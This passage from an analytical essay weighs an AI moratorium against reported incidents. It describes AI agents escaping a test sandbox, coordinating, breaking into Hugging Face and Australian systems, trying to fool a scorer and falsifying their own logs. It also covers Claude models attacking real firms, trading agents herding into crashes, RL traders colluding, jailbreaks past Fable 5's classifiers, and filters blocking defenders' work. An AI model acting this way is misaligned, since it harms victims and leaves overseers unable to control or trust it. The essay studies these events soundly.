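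Crashes also occurred without false news. In another test, a large seller lowered the price by 2.6 per cent over ten minutes, and 300 DeepSeek agents turned the dip into a crash in 94 per cent of runs because they sold once they were losing money. In a third, 400 of these agents deepened a fall modelled on the Flash Crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Luna's agents did neither, because they did not trade on price changes alone. A moratorium on all comparable models after such a crash would therefore have halted Luna, which had no part in it. However, all three models were at fault in the crash that followed the fake headline.

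The market in this simulation was small. The 400 agents together held shares worth $12 million, and their owners lost about 5 per cent after the headline, or roughly $600,000. Selling on that scale would hardly move the share price of a large company. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agentic accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and receive the same headline at nearly the same moment. When agents made decisions at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the original market in only 13 per cent of runs, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent.

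The simulation also assumed that some investors knew the share's true value and kept buying as the price fell, so it recovered within minutes. Real investors may be less certain of the value, or short of cash. The study is strong evidence that similar agents could cause a flash crash in a thinly traded share, but much weaker evidence that they could bring down a financial system.

### Traders that learn to manipulate prices

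In these experiments the agents did harm by reacting badly to news or prices. Trading software could also discover a harmful strategy that nobody gave it, which is closer to what people usually mean by a rogue model. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied traders that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat the profitable ones. Each trader was little more than a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation, not a language model.

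The programs learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively against each other, as members of a cartel would, and earned higher profits than competition would have allowed. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) gives two reasons for this. When prices contained little random noise, each program learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others into retaliating. When there was a lot of noise, the programs gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases it became harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected less of what traders knew.

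A later version that could plan ahead learned a worse strategy. When the asset's value rose, the programs bought together and pushed the price too high. They then sold to investors who follow price trends, and the price fell back. A person who arranged this with other traders would be breaking the law, but the programs did it without any agreement.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behaviour that involves no agreement or intent. The objection matters for assigning blame, but much less for stability, because a bubble does the same damage whether or not the behaviour behind it is called collusion. A more serious doubt is whether the results would hold outside the simulation. Goldstein thinks they should, because the programs cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. But the programs learned their strategies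 in a market the researchers designed, with a fixed set of other traders, and a real market has competitors who would notice a predictable bubble and bet against it.

If the results hold, they pose a problem for supporters of a moratorium. A ban on models above some level of computing power or general ability would not cover these programs, which need very little of either. A rule would have to cover how the programs learn or the trades they make.

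### How far AI agents trade today

Regulators have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and reduce the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

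These warnings are about the future of trading. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that at present trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. A survey cited in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* found that 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI, but that figure includes firms using agents to summarise company reports.

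Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster than professionals. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood has more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts. Their owners are probably more likely than a bank to use a popular model with its standard settings, and agents set up that way should behave most alike. These investors also have far less money than banks, so the most likely first accident is a crash in one small company's shares.

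Supervision lags behind both groups. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models in April, and that the new guidance does not cover agentic AI. It also notes that providers update hosted models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now trading. A single faulty update could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of accounts overnight. The provider could also reverse the update for all of them at once, which makes suspending that one model more practical than suspending software that each firm runs itself.

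The Bank is trying to find out which features of an agent cause herding. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes simulations of selling in a market already under stress. Breeden has also raised the possibility of market-wide safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

### Circuit breakers, order limits and kill switches

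Markets already have several safeguards against sudden price moves. US exchanges have circuit breakers that stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, and close the market for the day at 20 per cent. The exchanges used the 15-minute pause on four days in March 2020. For individual shares, a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down keeps the price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

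Order limits apply to a trader before an order reaches the exchange. An SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed set amounts of credit or capital. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels their outstanding orders and stops them from sending more.

Wang and Saxena tested the share-price pause and three other controls. The figures below show how far the price fell, on average, at its lowest point with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek did.

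| Control | Fake headline | Large seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US pause for single shares | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's holdings and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

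The existing pause never started in any of the 300 headline runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. The freeze worked much better because it responded to a sudden fall within a single minute, without waiting for a language model's output. But it also stopped agents in calm markets, about 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek's agents and 2.4 times for Gemini's.

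The effect of a loss limit also depends heavily on its design. For the results in the table, an agent that lost more than 3 per cent had to stop trading and keep its shares. When the researchers instead used stop-loss orders, which sold the shares at the same point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

These brakes act on prices and orders, so nobody has to decide which models are comparable, as they would for a ban. Stronger defences at the banks have the same advantage. The brakes would work equally well against a hacked agent, a table of numbers that had learned to manipulate prices, or another Knight Capital. They are also fast enough for a crash like the one in the simulation, which came about four minutes after the headline. No government could identify a model and order its withdrawal in that time.

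Safeguards against runaway trading can fail or be missing. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that accumulated its unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. The prospect of a trading halt can also frighten investors into selling early. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. Many cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker.

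A more basic problem is that limits on individual traders do not detect many traders selling at once. An investor who sells 300 shares breaks no credit limit, and neither do 400 investors who each sell 300 at the same time. A broker could see the pattern across its own customers, but only an exchange or a regulator could see it across several brokers. Existing rules therefore do not make a halt unnecessary. A freeze on all agents' orders in a share would come much closer to doing so, and Breeden's suggestion is a step toward such a freeze.

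After a serious crash, a regulator could reasonably stop AI agents from placing orders without human approval until such controls are in place, lifting the restriction for each broker once it installed them. This moratorium would cover only one use of AI, so the same models could still write code or find software flaws. But some agents buy when others sell, as Gemini's sometimes did, and removing them could make a fall worse. Critics of the 2008 ban on short selling similarly argued that it drove out useful traders. A halt on the models themselves would carry the same risk and have many other drawbacks, and it is hard to see what extra protection it would give the market.

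### A fall in AI companies' share prices

People sometimes use "AI crash" to mean a collapse in the share prices of AI companies. That could happen without a trading agent or a rogue model if investors decided they had paid too much. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported in September that Andrew Bailey was worried about a correction because investments in AI are concentrated and intertwined. Breeden is partly worried about debt. Large technology companies at first funded most of their data centres from cash flow and share capital, but their borrowing is rising rapidly, so a fall in prices could now hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

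The two risks could combine if bad news about AI companies set off a fall in the market that trading agents then made worse. In the first hour, people might not be able to tell how much of the fall was justified. Circuit breakers would be useful in both cases because they give people time to find out.

A moratorium would not help in a market crash. If AI shares fell because investors doubted that the companies would earn enough, an order to stop selling their best models would confirm that doubt. Even after an accident with trading agents, halting a whole class of models would cut the income of companies that have borrowed heavily against it, and could turn a brief crash in a few shares into a longer and broader one.

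## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The trading agents in those experiments mostly did what their owners set them up to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test broke into Hugging Face's computers without being asked to and spent days there. This is the clearest known case of a rogue model in the strict sense. The AI Kill Switch Act cites it, and the AI workers' petition followed soon after.

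### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Developers use such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs, so OpenAI ran this one without many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, played a smaller part. There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible.

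On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to get online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to the others.

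On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. By 11 July agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and on 12 July they spread through its internal systems. Some agents refused to take part, and a few wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Another paused because its task did not cover harming a real company, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO".

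Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, and says the company did not know which model was behind them. The company's defenders may not have been solely responsible for ending the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

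OpenAI took longer to notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then its agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

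### What later investigations corrected

OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked and how to fool it. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so none of this effort could have raised a score.

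The correction makes the behaviour more worrying because falsifying records, unlike taking a short cut by copying an answer, makes it harder to discover what the agent did.

OpenAI also wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The August report shows that the company had missed warning signs for weeks. In late May, one team had seen the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an alert led staff to an earlier version of the message board, and they decided that the test could continue. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, engineers rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing. If OpenAI had stopped one test in June and investigated properly,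 it might have prevented the whole incident.

OpenAI had also kept quiet about another incident. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators believe the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the counts of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which would help outsiders judge how far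 those agents strayed from their task.

### What the agents damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also got into four accounts on other online services and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company.

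Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. This finding matters more than the losses because many organisations download models from the site, so a few altered files could have spread the damage well beyond one company.

OpenAI's own losses were arguably as serious. Its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. The company reports no effect on customer data or its products. The response probably disrupted OpenAI more than the intrusion did, because the company paused training on its latest models, moved staff to security work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

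### What would count as national-security damage

A break-in at a technology company is a crime and a nuisance, but it does not necessarily weaken a country. Three other kinds of harm clearly would weaken one.

One harm is the loss of classified data, such as military plans, weapons designs or the names of intelligence sources. This harm is often permanent, because the data can't be made secret again once a rival has read it.

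Another kind of damage is disabling infrastructure or defences. An agent that shut down a regional power grid or a military communications network would do this kind of damage even if engineers restored service the same day, since an enemy might exploit the outage. Tampering with software that defence agencies rely on could have the same effect more slowly.

The worst damage from an attack could also come from retaliation, if a rival state mistook a rogue agent's intrusion, even a trivial one, for a deliberate act.

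No investigation has reported that the July incident caused any of these. Hugging Face is a private company, and nobody has reported the loss of classified data or the failure of a public service. The breach inside OpenAI comes closer to qualifying. In June the US government had treated two of Anthropic's models as sensitive enough for export controls, so an uncontrolled intruder with administrator access at a leading AI laboratory is at least a security concern.

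The incident shows how easily a victim could misread such an attack. Hugging Face had detailed logs and knew a great deal about AI, but its published guesses were that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses suggest a person with bad intentions. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the real cause was one of its own tests, which had gone wrong. A defence ministry that found the same agents in its network and traced them to American servers would have good reason to suspect American intelligence, and it might not believe an explanation that arrived the following week.

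States tolerate a lot of spying without retaliating, so the risk is probably small in ordinary times and much larger during a military crisis. A moratorium would also reduce it only indirectly. A duty to report escaped agents within hours, and a direct line between governments for doing so, would address the misunderstanding itself while leaving the models in use.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

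The Medicare case shows how long such a report can take to pass between parties, even friendly ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

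OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not very high. Marles was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to get in. The breach was the first known case of an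 AI agent entering the Australian government's systems without permission.

Because the victim here was a government, the breach is more plausibly a national-security matter than the Hugging Face attack, but it did no national-security damage by any of the three tests. The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, similarly finds that the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

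### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

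All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

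Anthropic at first considered these closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, at least for Mythos 5, which had plenty of evidence that the systems were real but kept finding reasons to discount it. Researchers replayed the run from various points and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

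### Whether the cause is shared

More cases have emerged since the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Axios reports that by late August Meta had also found that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking unauthorised actions in its own tests. Three developers and an independent tester have now reported such events, so the July incident is hard to regard as one company's bad luck.

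A repeated event need not have a single cause, though. In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, an agent kept working on a difficult or impossible task after it should have stopped. At OpenAI, training may have encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and sometimes earned rewards for it. Anthropic looked for a similar explanation but did not find a definitive one.

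The incidents also differed considerably. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, worked together and tampered with records, whereas each Claude model worked alone, used a connection that somebody had left open and hid nothing. Both companies' models seem to have been reckless, but there is much less evidence that models from companies other than OpenAI would organise themselves into a swarm.

Models from the same company can also differ considerably. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behaviour, and 30 per cent is still far too high to consider the fault fixed. But the results suggest that the fault does not simply grow with capability, so a moratorium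 on every model above some level of capability could halt a safer successor along with the model that caused the incident.

### Would better test environments be enough?

An opponent of a moratorium can reply that these cases have bad testing in common. In most of them, a company had told a model to hack something, turned off its usual safeguards and put it in an environment it could escape. If so, the remedy is to build better test environments and leave the models on sale.

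Good evidence supports this reply. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both companies made these estimates with hindsight and have an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but even if the hundredfold figure is much too high, the reduction would still be large.

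The reply doesn't fit the Medicare breach or the UK institute's case well. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending, so nobody had told it to hack anything, and the job would have been very difficult without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went beyond what anyone had authorised. Many of the agents that companies sell also need internet access. Companies can't isolate those agents, so protection has to come from the model's own behaviour and the safeguards around it.

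Sealing a test environment prevents damage only if the seal holds, and OpenAI had checked its environment and believed it was secure. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic agrees that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers of protection, and reports that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

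Better test environments would therefore have prevented most of the known harm, including the Hugging Face attack, with far less disruption than a moratorium. But they would not fix the underlying recklessness. How much that matters depends on how well the safeguards on public models work, and the July incident provides little evidence about this because those safeguards were switched off.

### The models that refused to help

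Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events quickly. It first tried hosted frontier models, presumably American ones, though it did not name the providers. Their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside company.

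Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. But in this episode defenders lost the use of hosted models just after an attack, as they would under a moratorium. If the moratorium also covered open-weight models, they would lose their fallback too. The moratorium would need an exemption for defenders that worked from the first hour, with approvals already in place.

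### What a halt would have had to cover

The model that led the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban only on releasing models would not have affected it. Suspending the model would not have prevented the main attack, because nobody knew which model to suspend until a week later, on 20 July. By then OpenAI had begun shutting down the test runs on its own initiative, and it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

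A moratorium on development could have prevented the attack if it had been in force by May, when OpenAI began the training runs that produced the model. But a moratorium imposed in response to damage always starts after the first disaster, so it has to be justified by preventing the next one. In this case, the practice that most needed stopping was companies running highly capable agents with reduced safeguards in environments that no outsider had checked, which is much narrower than AI development.

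Both companies halted roughly that activity without being ordered to. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of trouble. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government order could come that quickly, but a law could require every developer to have such a rule and let inspectors check that staff follow it.

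A compulsory halt on risky tests would have a serious drawback if releases continued, because developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. The public would then be using models that were less well understood. To prevent this, any model that had not completed its tests would have to be held back from release until testing could safely resume.

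## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5, a widely available AI model, out of use, the first time it had used them this way. The suspension is the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument for a moratorium, though an imperfect one, because officials feared misuse rather than a rogue model and nobody had shown that the model had done any damage.

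### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the government had known the date in advance and had not objected. Fable 5 came with classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers. When they detected what looked like hacking, they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted defenders, as Mythos Preview had in April.

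On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was an unlikely source for such a report because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic did not comply, and the Commerce Department's order arrived that afternoon. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

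Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

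Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and some of its own engineers were foreign, so the only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. A narrower restriction would have left Anthropic's customers with the same difficulty. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company's sales or coding software might call Fable 5 in the background and so give foreign employees indirect access.

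The government may not have cared much about nationality. The focus on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Export law let the Commerce Department act within hours by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence. The executive order of 2 June gave the government no power to halt a release, as Perez notes.

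Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is a poor fit for the order, which also cut off hospitals in Britain.

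It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, because the user gets answers but never obtains the model's trained parameters. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not in itself an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible, since some answers might themselves be controlled information. A customer with employees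 in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Lutnick did not explain what the danger was, which military use he had in mind or what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about all three points in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged those models by the same standard.

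### What Amazon found

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed outside description of the Amazon report. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems but responded to a more innocent-sounding one. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and thinks it should never have led to an export control.

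Anthropic accepts that the method bypassed its safeguards. It argues that the result was unremarkable because all eight other models it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit in the report. Several less capable models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found.

Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wanted its product back on sale, and it chose both the tests and the models. It also chose to show the report to Moussouris, who had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools. But the claim is specific and easy to check. Amazon and the government both had the report, and neither has publicly disputed the result.

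More worrying evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute. On the day of the release, one of its researchers announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several steps of a malicious task. It is unclear whether this finding influenced the order.

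### The government's case

The administration never published its evidence, so its case must be reconstructed from officials' remarks, some of them anonymous. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between the consumer product and a cyber weapon, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

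Other officials supported this account, telling Politico that they had tried for hours to get Anthropic's cooperation and that the controls were a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that nothing would have happened if it had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the report.

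The order may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 gives an outsider nothing that Mythos 5's approved users did not already have, whereas a leak to China would be a reason to cut off both models. But the report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

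In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed the evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that they did not have to. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order, which is little time to evaluate a new jailbreak thoroughly, although the centre could have tested the model earlier.

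An official answered the charge of singling out one company by telling Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. The official added that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration first. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that if the safeguards are easy to bypass, releasing Fable 5 comes close to releasing Mythos 5, and that a government might well intervene if another technology posed a risk of that size.

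Critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Whoever is right, a moratorium on every model above some level would be harder to use against a disfavoured company than a power to suspend one named model, because it would also affect the company's competitors.

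### If weaker models can do the same

If Anthropic's tests were sound, a hacker who wanted the demonstrated exploit on 13 June could have got it from any of the eight other models, so suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to prevent that attack. If the exploit was dangerous enough to justify a suspension, the government should have stopped the other eight as well. One of them came from Moonshot, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department does not control. Stopping all these models would have deprived programmers and defenders of most of their best tools because of flaws that were already public or that Amazon had planted.

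The government's best reply is that the exploit revealed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that might, with more work, release abilities no other public model has. Haiku 4.5 has no further abilities to release. Equal performance by weak and strong models on an easy task is little evidence of how they would compare on a hard one. On this view, officials were right to ignore the eight other models, because they were worried about what else Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

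Even a small chance of someone gaining full access to Mythos-level hacking could matter. If that access would lead to $10 billion of damage, and the Amazon report implied a 1 per cent chance of someone gaining it before Anthropic could respond, the expected loss would be $100 million, which might justify a short suspension. If the chance was one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100,000, far too small to justify shutting down a product used around the world. These figures are invented, and the government has not published a real estimate.

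The public evidence about the size of that chance is mixed. The UK institute's rapid progress suggests that a serious breach was a real possibility. But Anthropic said before the order that outside testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media describes a private bounty scheme that drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreaks. A few other testers did get through, but in the most striking case they needed five days of repeated attempts to exploit one browser flaw. Anthropic also says that the Amazon method reached only tasks that the company blocks as a precaution. The company sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get past this margin before it reaches anything dangerous.

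The way the suspension ended also weakens the government's reply. Anthropic's new filter blocks the method in the Amazon report. If officials were worried about that method, the eight other models show that little was at stake. If they were worried that the safeguards in general were too weak for such a capable model, fixing one gap should not have satisfied them. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view accurately, the old safeguards were apparently adequate apart from one narrow gap.

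### Would the same standard halt every new release?

Whether the order's standard would halt nearly all new releases, as Anthropic claimed, depends on what that standard was.

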